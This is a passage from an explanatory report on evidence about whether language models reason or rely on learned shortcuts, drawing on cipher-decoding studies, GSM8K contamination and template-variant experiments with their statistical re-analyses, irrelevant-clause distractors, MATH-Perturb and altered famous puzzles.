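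The table shows how often each of these things happened when Prabhakar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 likely and 100 unlikely words at two shifts. A chain counts as right if its letters spell the correct word.

| Words | Shift | Right chain, right answer | Right chain, wrong answer | Wrong chain, right answer | Wrong chain, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
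| Likely | 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Unlikely | 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Unlikely | 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

For likely words at a shift of 13, 55 of the 70 correct answers came after a wrong chain of thought. For unlikely words at a shift of 4, GPT-4 spelled out the correct string 21 times but gave a different final answer in 14 of them. Its bias toward real words is a shortcut that helps when the answer is a real word and hurts when it isn't.

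The researchers suggest that GPT-4 could reach an answer in two ways at a shift of 13. It could read off the letters it had just written, or decode the word directly using what it had learned from rot-13 text. At a shift of 4 it probably lacked the second method, so it was less able to correct a wrong chain. This would explain why GPT-4 recovered 19 unlikely strings from wrong chains at a shift of 13 but only one at a shift of 4.

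Unlike GPT-4's answers, the letter-by-letter work in its chains hardly depended on how likely the word was, and it was no better at the familiar shift of 13 than at the easy shift of 4. At 13, GPT-4 spelled out 16% of both the likely and the unlikely words correctly. At 4, it spelled out 26% of the likely words and 21% of the unlikely ones, a gap small enough to be chance. Most of the influence of likely words, and much of the advantage at 13, seems to have arisen when GPT-4 put the letters together.

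This is the study's best evidence for a general procedure with errors, although it comes from only two shifts. The accuracy figures also don't fit a constant error rate per move. GPT-4 got 26% of chains right at a shift of 4, which takes 28 moves, so its implied error rate was about 4.7% per move. At that rate, it would get only about 1% right at a shift of 13, which takes 91 moves, but it got 16% right. Either familiarity helped with single letters as well, or GPT-4 was not moving through the alphabet one place at a time.

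The table also seems to conflict with a statement elsewhere in the paper that final answers were generally less accurate than the chains. In three of the four cases here, the final answers were more accurate. The statement may hold at other shifts, but the discrepancy leaves some doubt about how often GPT-4's corrections helped overall.

GPT-4 needed a chain of thought even though it often departed from it. When the researchers told it to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, and in one version to think of the letter without writing it down, accuracy fell to about the level of the standard prompt. The content of the written letters therefore mattered, whereas the specially trained models of Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman could use strings of dots in place of a chain of thought.

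Errors in the example made much less difference. When the prompt described a shift of 13 but worked through an example with a shift of 14, or with random letters, GPT-4 did about as well as before. It apparently used the example to learn how to lay out an answer and got the method from elsewhere.

### The heuristics objection

A discussion under the LessWrong post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* raised a more basic doubt about the decline with larger shifts. The post suggests that everything a neural network does can be usefully described as a combination of heuristics, which it defines as simple, local functions learned from the training data, such as a rule that links the Eiffel Tower to Paris.

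One commenter cited the cipher study as evidence that models are more than this. The post's author was not persuaded, and took the evidence for reasoning to be only that GPT-4 did better with a shift of 5 than with a shift of 10. A model that had learned one heuristic for turning B into A, another for turning C into B, and so on, with a limited ability to chain them, would also get worse as the shift increased.

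The commenter replied that the most common shift in the cipher task is 13, while the simplest is 1. A collection of shallow rules should do best on a shift of 13, and a general algorithm should do best on a shift of 1. GPT-4 did well on both, so it seemed to combine the two approaches.

A shift of 1 is a poor example for this argument because it is common as well as simple, and GPT-4 could already decode it without a chain of thought. The recovery in accuracy towards a shift of 25 is better evidence. Shifts in the low twenties are rare online, and the only obvious reason a shift of 25 is easier than a shift of 20 is that it takes fewer moves. A collection of tables learned from common ciphers wouldn't produce that pattern.

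But it doesn't rule out the author's version, in which small rules combine. By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed mostly about words. The author accepted that chained heuristics could produce behaviour that others would call reasoning, and the commenter complained that people often take "heuristic" to mean something that can't generalise. A set of rules that moves any letter one place, and that the model can apply repeatedly, does generalise. If it fails more often as the chain gets longer, it is a noisy procedure, whatever rules it is made of.

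If the author's proposal is right, researchers should be able to find separate parts of a network that shift single letters and other parts that combine them. Researchers have looked for parts of this kind in studies of how language models do arithmetic. Without such evidence the idea is hard to refute, and the author admits that a large enough bag of heuristics can describe almost anything.

### Other tasks and a reasoning model

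Likelihood and familiarity also affect tasks other than ciphers. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. The phrase "reverse alphabetical order" is about 150 times rarer in C4 than "alphabetical order". The gap was much smaller for sorting numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%.

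The effect of extra steps has narrower support, since Prabhakar and colleagues measured it only on ciphers. They chose ciphers because difficulty and familiarity are hard to separate in other tasks, which also makes it hard to say how far the result extends. Unlike decoding a cipher, solving a school mathematics problem involves reading a story and choosing operations.

They also ran each test only once, with the randomness in the models' choice of words set to the minimum. The results therefore show that errors became more common as the work increased, but not whether GPT-4 would have got the same word right on another try. "Noisy" here describes the pattern across problems, and GPT-4 might fail on the same words every time.

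In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, a reasoning model released after GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, on some of the tasks from their earlier study. On ciphers, it still did better when the answer was likely, scoring 92% when the answer was most likely and 47% when it was least likely. Both scores are far above GPT-4's 51% and 13%, although GPT-4 had answered without writing any steps.

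Familiarity mattered much less for o1-preview than for earlier models, but a test that is too easy can hide its effect. On likely sentences, o1-preview was about as accurate with a shift of 12 as with a shift of 13, and it did better with 13 only when the sentences were less likely. In sorting tasks, alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order seemed equally easy until the researchers used lists in which every word began with "i". On those lists, reverse order was clearly harder.

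The researchers also used the length of the model's chain of thought as a measure of difficulty. OpenAI didn't reveal what o1-preview wrote while it worked, but reported how many tokens it used. The model used far more tokens for the rare cipher shift than for the common one, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. This is consistent with a model that can make up for an unfamiliar task by doing more work, perhaps by checking itself more often. The model could also have tried several approaches and kept the one that gave the most plausible sentence. McCoy and colleagues mention this as one way that a preference for likely text could survive training for reasoning.

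Telling these apart would require seeing the chain of thought, as Prabhakar and colleagues could with GPT-4. Accuracy would be even less informative for newer models that decode nearly every message correctly, so a useful replication would have to compare chain lengths or use much longer and stranger messages. It would also have to stop the model from running code, because a few lines of Python can decode any shift without error.

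## Familiar questions with new names and numbers

The cipher studies compared common tasks with rare ones. School mathematics allows a closer comparison, because researchers can write new questions that resemble those in a well-known benchmark. For GSM8K, they have written new questions and also changed the names and numbers in old ones. The comparison is fair only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones, and much of the later argument was about whether they were harder.

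### Newly written questions

In 2024 the data company Scale AI paid people to write new problems in the style of GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team tried to keep the two sets equally hard. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote an original one with a set number of steps, without using a language model. Someone else then solved the problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. After a further quality check, 1,375 of the 2,108 problems remained. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, since models make more mistakes with larger numbers.

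The final 1,205 problems in GSM1k seem to match GSM8K well. People who saw one of them alongside four GSM8K problems picked it out 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, and solved slightly more from GSM1k than from GSM8K (4.36 on average, against 4.07).

Models' scores fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems, according to the published paper, though a web summary by Zhang and colleagues gives 13%. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, did about equally well on both sets.

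A model is overfitted to a benchmark if it does better on it than on equivalent new problems. Zhang and colleagues stress that overfitted models can still solve new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6 points on GSM1k but solved over half of its problems, about as many as a Llama model more than 25 times its size.

To test whether contamination caused the drops, the researchers measured how likely each model was to generate the text of the GSM8K test questions. Models that were more likely to generate it tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was fairly loose. The paper gives 0.36 as the correlation in one place and as its square in another. The mathematics model Llemma was trained on data that included a few GSM8K questions, yet its accuracy hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the test questions a rather low probability.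 The researchers suggest that some developers train on data that resemble the benchmark, or release whichever version of a model scores best on it, either of which would inflate a score even if the test questions were not in the training data.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept the test questions out of the training data for its largest model alone. They think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test. This seems right, because memorising a question can raise a model's score only if the model would otherwise get it wrong. For the same reason, a strong model could have memorised many of the questions without showing a drop.

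Memorisation therefore explains only a small part of these scores. Shortcuts could explain more, because the writers had GSM8K problems in front of them.

### From a question to a template

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed existing questions instead. They chose 100 questions at random from the GSM8K test set, turned each into a template, and generated 50 variants from each template. The resulting 5,000 questions made up 50 versions of a 100-question test, which the team gave to 25 models with eight worked examples in each prompt.

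In one of the original questions, somebody gets out toys for a nephew. There are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. How many balls were in the tube? The other toys add up to 48, so the tube held 14 balls.

The template replaces the name and the numbers with blanks, gives a range for each number, and requires the four kinds of toy to add up to the total. In one variant, Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings, and the total is 238. The method is the same as before, and the answer is 90.

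The team checked ten variants of each template by hand. They also reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly, in case the question was faulty.

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the variants than on the 100 originals. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, but Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1% and Phi-2 from 53% to 41.4%. New names alone made little difference on average, and most of the decline came from new numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one reason for the higher scores on the originals. They also argued that the models' sensitivity to new numbers supported their hypothesis that the models imitate solution steps from training. They based that hypothesis partly on two other sets of questions, one with extra steps and one with irrelevant clauses.

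### How precise is a score out of 100?

A score on 100 questions is only an estimate of how a model would do on all questions of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true accuracy, calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. ICLR Blogposts used the Wilson interval, which for an observed accuracy p̂ on N questions is

(p̂ + z<sup>2</sup>/2N ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z<sup>2</sup>/4N<sup>2</sup>)) / (1 + z<sup>2</sup>/N), with z = 1.96.

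The interval for a score of 95 out of 100 runs from about 89% to 98%. The interval for Phi-3.5-mini's score of 88 runs from about 80% to 93%, which includes the model's score on the variants.

A more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), is less suitable for small tests. If a model gets all 100 questions right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such methods usually give intervals that are much too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions.

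The Apple team reported that most of the drops were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce drops so large. But their test treated the score on the original 100 questions as exactly known, and only the scores on the variants as uncertain. The blog post used Fisher's exact test, which allows for uncertainty in both. Under that test, only three of the 25 models were significantly worse on the variants at the 5% level (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2), and one, Llama3-8b, was significantly better.

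To check whether so many small drops could be a coincidence, the blog post used one model from each of seven families, because many of the 25 models are versions of one another and so aren't separate pieces of evidence. It applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on the direction and relative size of each model's change. The two-sided p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. The post calls this weak evidence of a decline. The test could hardly have given strong evidence with only seven models, since its lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/128, or about 0.016.

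In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results would not be significant under the blog post's assumptions, but they rejected those assumptions. They argued that somebody who understands a question will get it right whatever names it uses, so anyone who solves the original should also solve every renamed version. Gemma2-9b didn't do this. The researchers admitted that people also make slips, but thought these would be very rare on such simple problems.

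The criticism of Fisher's test is fair, because the test ignores which variants came from which original and so discards useful information. But requiring a model never to fail tests its reliability, and a noisy reasoner would fail too.

### Larger numbers in the variants

Even a clear decline wouldn't show that the models had relied on memory or shortcuts if the variants were harder. In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500, up from 62 in the original question, and the number of bouncy balls ranges from 85 to 200, up from 14. The template therefore can't reproduce the original question.

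By the blog post's estimate, the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by 4.5 points, which is most of the 5.9 points it lost across all 100 templates. But the estimate covers only this template, and the numbers in the others may not have grown as much.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the numbers had not grown enough to matter. The variants have more three-digit answers than GSM8K and fewer with one or two digits, but models such as Gemma2-9b are nearly perfect at adding numbers of that size. The team also checked the equations in solutions written by Gemma2-9b-it, a version trained to follow instructions, and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants.

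By the p<sup>n</sup> formula, this small gap lowers the chance of getting four equations right from 95.7% to 93.4%. Arithmetic would then account for about 2 of the 8 points that Gemma2-9b-it lost, which is too much to ignore but leaves most of the drop unexplained.

### Comparing each question with its own variants

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, went further and ran 20 of the 25 models again. They left out OpenAI's four models and one from Microsoft, so the largest model in their study has 27 billion parameters. Having the result for every question allowed them to use a mixed-effects model, which gives each template its own baseline difficulty. If P is the chance of a correct answer to a question from template t, their first model is

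log(P / (1 − P)) = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>·Variant + u<sub>t</sub>.

The variable Variant is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. The term u<sub>t</sub> measures how much easier or harder template t is than average, with a normal distribution across templates as a modelling assumption. The coefficient b<sub>1</sub> measures how the odds of success change between an original question and a variant from the same template.

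The second model adds a term for the size of the numbers:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>·Variant + b<sub>2</sub>·(γ − average γ) + u<sub>t</sub>.

Here γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in the question, so it rises by 1 whenever one of them gets ten times larger. It is about 5.1 for the original toy question and 7.4 for Valeria's version. The researchers estimated that each extra unit of γ multiplies Phi-3.5-mini's odds of success by 0.74. The larger numbers in Valeria's version would therefore roughly halve the odds, lowering a 90% chance of success to about 82%.

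The researchers used a bootstrap to measure the uncertainty in these estimates. They drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and fitted the statistical model again. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. Each draw of a template included its original question and all 50 variants. Drawing single questions would have treated the variants as independent evidence, but a language model that gets one variant wrong will often get the others wrong too. If nearly all of the 2,000 estimates of b<sub>1</sub> are negative, the decline probably doesn't depend on which templates happened to be in the test. The p-value is twice the share of estimates that fall on the less common side of zero.

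By this method, eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants. The table gives their results. An odds ratio of 0.5 means the odds of a correct answer were half as high on a variant as on the original.

| Model | Originals | Variants | p-value | Corrected p-value | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
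| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.250 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.432 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.432 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.432 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.443 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.588 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.588 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

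Running 20 tests will produce about one false alarm on average, even if no model has really got worse. The corrected p-values allow for this. The Holm-Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19, and so on. Only Phi-2's result is still significant after the correction. The headline figure of eight uses the uncorrected values, because Długosz and colleagues were mainly interested in how individual models fail.

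They also confirmed that the toy template was not a special case by comparing the whole numbers in the originals with those in the variants. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12. This means that for some value, the share of numbers at or below it was 12 percentage points higher in the originals than in the variants.

Once the researchers allowed for number size, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models: Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, Gemma-2b and Gemma-7b-it. This doesn't mean that larger numbers fully explain these drops. On the log-odds scale, the estimated effect shrank by about half for Phi-3.5-mini, but only by about a fifth for Gemma-2b and Gemma-7b-it. The effect for the two Gemma models had been barely significant before the adjustment, so a small reduction was enough to make it non-significant.

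The fitted models also show that templates differ greatly in difficulty. For Phi-2, the odds of success are about 140 times as high on a template one standard deviation easier than average as on one a standard deviation harder. The number of steps can't account for this. If Phi-2 had the same chance of error on every step and solved 40% of four-step problems, its odds would be only about nine times as high with two steps as with eight. Either some steps are far more error-prone than others, which fits the looser version of noisy reasoning, or some templates need a method that Phi-2 lacks.

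### Why the two re-analyses disagree

The blog post found that three of 25 models got worse, and Długosz and colleagues found that eight of 20 did. They used different data and different tests. The blog post relied on Apple's published scores, which appear to contain a copying error. Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b each have exactly the same variant score and standard deviation as their own instruction-tuned versions.

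Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b account for two of the blog post's four significant results. In the published scores, Gemma-7b fell from 50% on the originals to 25.6% on the variants, but in the new runs it scored 48% and 47.7%. Llama3-8b had apparently improved from 61% to 74.6%, but in the new runs it fell from 55% to 47.4%. Other scores changed too, by up to 22 points on the originals. Długosz and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to model updates, since the Apple paper doesn't list the versions tested.

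However, most of the difference in the counts comes from the statistical tests. An ordinary comparison of two proportions on the new scores would show only two of the 20 models to be significantly worse (Phi-2 and Gemma-2b). The mixed-effects model detects more because it compares each original question with its own variants. Similarly, a medical study can detect a smaller effect by measuring the same patients before and after treatment than by comparing separate groups, where differences between patients would hide part of the effect.

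#### A drop that is not significant

Neither re-analysis rules out a drop in the other models' accuracy. At an accuracy of 80%, a score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If a model's true accuracy were 5 points lower on the variants, an ordinary statistical test would detect the drop only about a quarter of the time. Generating more variants would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 original questions. Detecting a 5-point drop four times out of five would take about 500 originals.

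The mixed-effects model is more sensitive, but it is still limited to the same 100 templates. For Phi-3-medium, whose accuracy fell from 91% to 88.2%, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.13 to 1.56, so the true effect could be anything from a large drop to a moderate improvement.

The combined results suggest that the decline is real. In the new runs, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5 points. But every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be easier than their variants, for example because their numbers were smaller, nearly all the scores would fall even if no model had memorised anything.

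### Different ways of failing

To find out why the eight models did worse, Długosz and colleagues tested them again with four other prompts. Two reworded the worked examples, one of them under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two asked for a short Python program, which the researchers ran so that the computer did the arithmetic. The table shows the average change from originals to variants for the eight models.

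| Prompt | Average change on the variants |
|---|---|
| Original | −9.2 points |
| Reworded | −4.0 points |
| Reworded, with headings | −3.2 points |
| Python program | +0.4 points |
| Python program, with headings | −1.3 points |

Some of the improvement is to be expected, because the researchers picked these models for their large drops under the original prompt, and unusually large drops tend to shrink when measured again. Still, both the drops and the effect of larger numbers almost disappeared when the models wrote programs.

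The result is clearest for Phi-2, whose drop persisted with both reworded prompts but disappeared with the program prompts. With the simpler program prompt, its score rose from 40% to 67% on the variants but only from 60% to 63% on the originals. The researchers conclude that Phi-2 is weak at arithmetic and that its reasoning is largely intact. GSM1k supports this to some extent, since Phi-2 lost only 6 points there, on problems with answers of matching size.

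However, one of Phi-2's answers shows a different problem. In the question, Liam hires a car for six hours, with the first hour free. The first paid hour costs $13 and each later hour costs twice that. Phi-2 doubled the price again for every hour. It also continued past the forty-fifth hour, although Liam had only five to pay for, and better arithmetic would not have prevented that error.

The researchers suggest that Gemma-2b has difficulty keeping track of which number belongs to which object, because its accuracy no longer dropped on the variants when the prompt had headings. The scores support this only weakly, because the gap closed mostly through lower accuracy on the original questions. Compared with the other reworded prompt, the headings raised accuracy on the variants from 11% to 14.5% but lowered it on the originals from 21% to 12%.

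Llama-3-8B had trouble with the format. Its accuracy on the originals fell from 55% to 21% with the first reworded prompt and to 16% with the headings, and it often gave no answer. The researchers compare this to how people do worse when they attempt two tasks at once.

The other two models with drops that number size couldn't explain were Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, which was trained for mathematics. Their drops were significant only with the original prompt. After ruling out the alternatives they tested, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for this except that the models were repeating patterns learned in training. Neither drop is significant after correction, so both could be due to chance, but these are still the two models for which learned patterns are the best available explanation.

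### Do arithmetic slips count as failures of reasoning?

Długosz and colleagues share the blog post's view that a model which sets up the right sum but adds it up wrongly has not failed the test they care about. The Apple team shares it too, and said it had kept the numbers close to their original ranges because it was more interested in logic than in arithmetic. The three groups disagree about how often models made such arithmetic errors.

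Arithmetic errors and wrong methods are equally bad for anyone who needs the right answer, but telling them apart helps predict where a model will fail next. If a model's errors are only arithmetic, they should increase with the size of the numbers and disappear when the model has a calculator. This is roughly what happened with Phi-2, and it is what we would expect from noisy reasoning.

The two kinds of error are not always separate, though. Długosz and colleagues cite an experiment in which Safal Shrestha and co-authors put much larger numbers into GSM8K questions and found that models often made more logical errors as well as more arithmetical ones. The size of a number doesn't affect whether to add or subtract it, so a model that chooses the wrong operation more often when the numbers are large isn't just making arithmetical slips. It may be relying on what school problems usually look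 like, or the longer numbers may make the rest of the question harder to keep track of.

A single answer can also contain both kinds of mistake. When Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 tried the question about Valeria's toys, it added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total of 238 from 158, got −80, and said that the question must contain an error. A calculator would have corrected the addition, but the model would still have subtracted the wrong way round.

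## Questions built to trigger a learned pattern

An error like Mistral's is hard to classify afterwards, because a slip and a learned shortcut can both produce a wrong sum. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing questions on which a shortcut and a general procedure give different answers. Each question contains a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, but adding the cue doesn't make the steps to the right answer any harder.

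In Apple's problem about a boy who picks kiwis, five of the kiwis are small. Random slips would make the total too high on some tries and too low on others, but a model that subtracts the small kiwis would be exactly five too low. Random error can't explain that mistake if it keeps appearing.

This is the strongest design for finding shortcuts, but it works only if a careful reader would ignore the cue and the new question is no harder in other ways. Most disputes about these experiments concern one of those conditions.

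### Irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues called their test with irrelevant clauses GSM-NoOp because the added clauses require no operation. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0% on this test, and some models' scores fell by as much as 65%.

A constant error rate per step can't produce a fall of this size. If GPT-4o solves 94.9% of four-step problems, it makes an error on about 1.3% of steps. At that rate, under the p<sup>n</sup> formula, it would take 31 extra steps to lower accuracy as much as the single clause did.

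The models still struggled when Mirzadeh and colleagues gave them several solved versions of the same question, or solved questions with similar irrelevant clauses. The team thinks this is probably because the problems in the training data contained only the information needed to solve them. A model trained on such problems could learn to use every number it sees.

#### Were the clauses really irrelevant?

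Apple did not release the GSM-NoOp questions, so a replication in March 2026 used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a supposedly irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 template questions, and 945 of the results were usable. The replication tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. With all the clauses included, accuracy fell about as far as in Apple's test.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as truly irrelevant. On those 117 questions, the drop shrank to 0–2 percentage points and was not statistically significant for any of the three models. Progress since 2024 can't explain the change, because the replication used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

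On this view, the models made a reasonable guess about what the questioner wanted. Someone who bothers to mention that some fruit is unusually small may want it left out of the count. At least one of the rejected clauses was certainly a bad distractor. It said a review had changed three of a basketball player's three-point baskets to two-pointers, which would lower his total.

Other rejections are harder to justify. One rejected clause gave a sale price from the previous month, and another gave the weight of bags in the previous season. A careful reader would ignore both. But GPT-5.5 kept a similar clause, about the unpaid days a worker had taken off in February, in a question about a later period.

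The audit could also be circular. A clause that one language model tends to use may look relevant to another for the same reason, since the two learned from much of the same text. Removing every clause that GPT-5.5 found ambiguous might therefore remove the ones that trigger the shortcut. Both accounts would then predict little or no drop in accuracy on the remaining questions.

The sample size matters less. With 117 questions and an accuracy near 95%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the test could have missed a small drop but not one of 30 points.

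Claude Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses and kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. Their agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the auditors differed mostly in how strict they were. At those two rates, kappa can't be higher than about 0.40, even if Opus kept every clause that GPT-5.5 did. No model had a significant drop on Opus's larger set either, so the finding doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's strictness.

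The obvious next step is to test people on questions containing these clauses. If nearly everyone ignored the detail about the small kiwis, it would be hard to argue that the models had made a reasonable guess. Neither Apple's study nor the replication included such a test.

Even then, the two explanations would overlap. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so expecting a new one to matter is both sensible and a shortcut. The replication shows that models react to only some added numbers, but not why they react to those.

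#### Other distractors

A distractor that gives somebody else's number is less ambiguous than one that describes the objects being counted. *DAGGER* (2026) added distractors of the first kind, among others, to school problems in Bangla, and kept the 3,685 problems that passed two checks. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), which reviews the results, reports that ordinary models lost up to 41 points and reasoning models lost 14 to 20, although the reasoning models wrote five times as much. All seven models had only 3 to 12 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the leading models.

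Added text also makes a question longer, which could cause errors by itself. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that as distractors became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and models wrote longer chains of thought. Longer distractors did not have the same effect on chain length. The models therefore seem to have mistaken similar text for useful information, as they would if they were relying on a shortcut.

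### Problems that need a new method

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed problems so that a familiar method would no longer work. They started with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark taken from American high-school competitions. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem, changing as few words as possible. Both versions had new answers, but only the first could be solved in the same way as the original.

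In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and the task is to find the chance that three of them, chosen at random, are sitting next to each other. The answer is 1/12. In the harder version, the three people speak in a set order, and the first and third speakers must both sit next to the second. The person sitting in the middle of the three speaks second in only a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36.

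| Model | Original | Same method works | New method needed | Errors in the last set that repeat the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 5 of 77 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |

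The small reasoning model o1-mini scored 16.49 points lower when the problem needed a new method than when the old one still worked. Changing only the wording had no such effect.

However, the new methods were also harder. The writers sometimes raised the degree of a polynomial, or made a number so large that nobody could solve the problem by trying every case. A model that reasoned noisily but never used a shortcut would also do worse on such problems. *RIDE* (2025) reports that altered mathematics problems lowered the scores of newer models, including GPT-5, but it has the same limitation because the problems were deliberately made harder.

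The content of the errors is more informative than their number. Nine of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers were the correct answer to the original problem, far more than random slips would produce. That count misses cases where a model used the old method but got a new number from it, so Huang and colleagues read through 20 errors from each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to what they call memorisation and this report calls a shortcut, meaning that the model kept an old assumption or used a known technique without checking that it still applied.

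In the harder version, o1-mini failed 56 problems that it had solved in at least one of the easier versions. If shortcuts caused 40% of those failures, they lowered its score by about 8 points, roughly half of the drop. This estimate is very uncertain because a sample of 20 errors is consistent with a true share from about 22% to 61%.

Repeated attempts at two of the problems make it harder to separate shortcuts from noise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the harder seating problem in half of 20 attempts, and about a third of its mistakes came from treating it as the original problem. Another problem was changed to ask for only the smallest solution instead of all of them. o1-mini answered it correctly in 15 of 20 attempts and listed every solution in the other five. Whether it made this mistake on a given attempt was partly a matter of chance.

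This also makes another of the study's results harder to interpret. When the prompt included the original problem with its solution, o1-mini solved 24 of the harder problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved. Huang and colleagues attribute the new failures to the misleading example. But some answers would have changed if the researchers had run the same prompt twice, and they don't report how many.

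### Famous puzzles made trivial

The difficulty problem goes away if the altered question is easier than the original. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers in each to make the answer obvious. They called the altered versions "unpuzzles".

In one of the puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and proving it takes some ingenuity. In the unpuzzle there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, which leaves every chameleon maroon.

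Noisy reasoning predicts higher scores on the unpuzzles, because they need less work. All ten models did worse on them.

To test whether the familiar text was responsible, the researchers rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with a new setting but the same logic. The chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. The last two columns of the table cover only these 64 questions, so the unpuzzle scores appear twice.

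| Model | Famous puzzle (97) | Unpuzzle (97) | Unpuzzle (64) | Unpuzzle in a new setting (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 55% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models given the rewritten test did better in the new setting. o3 improved by only about three questions, but it is hard to explain why every model improved unless the familiar wording had been causing errors.

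The solutions support the same conclusion. Four people read them and marked any assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. Of o1's 39 wrong solutions to unpuzzles, 32 contained such material, and 22 of those were almost identical to the solution for the original puzzle. Some solutions with correct answers contained it too. For the chameleons, o1 correctly answered yes, but its only reason was that the standard proof of impossibility no longer worked. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair up.

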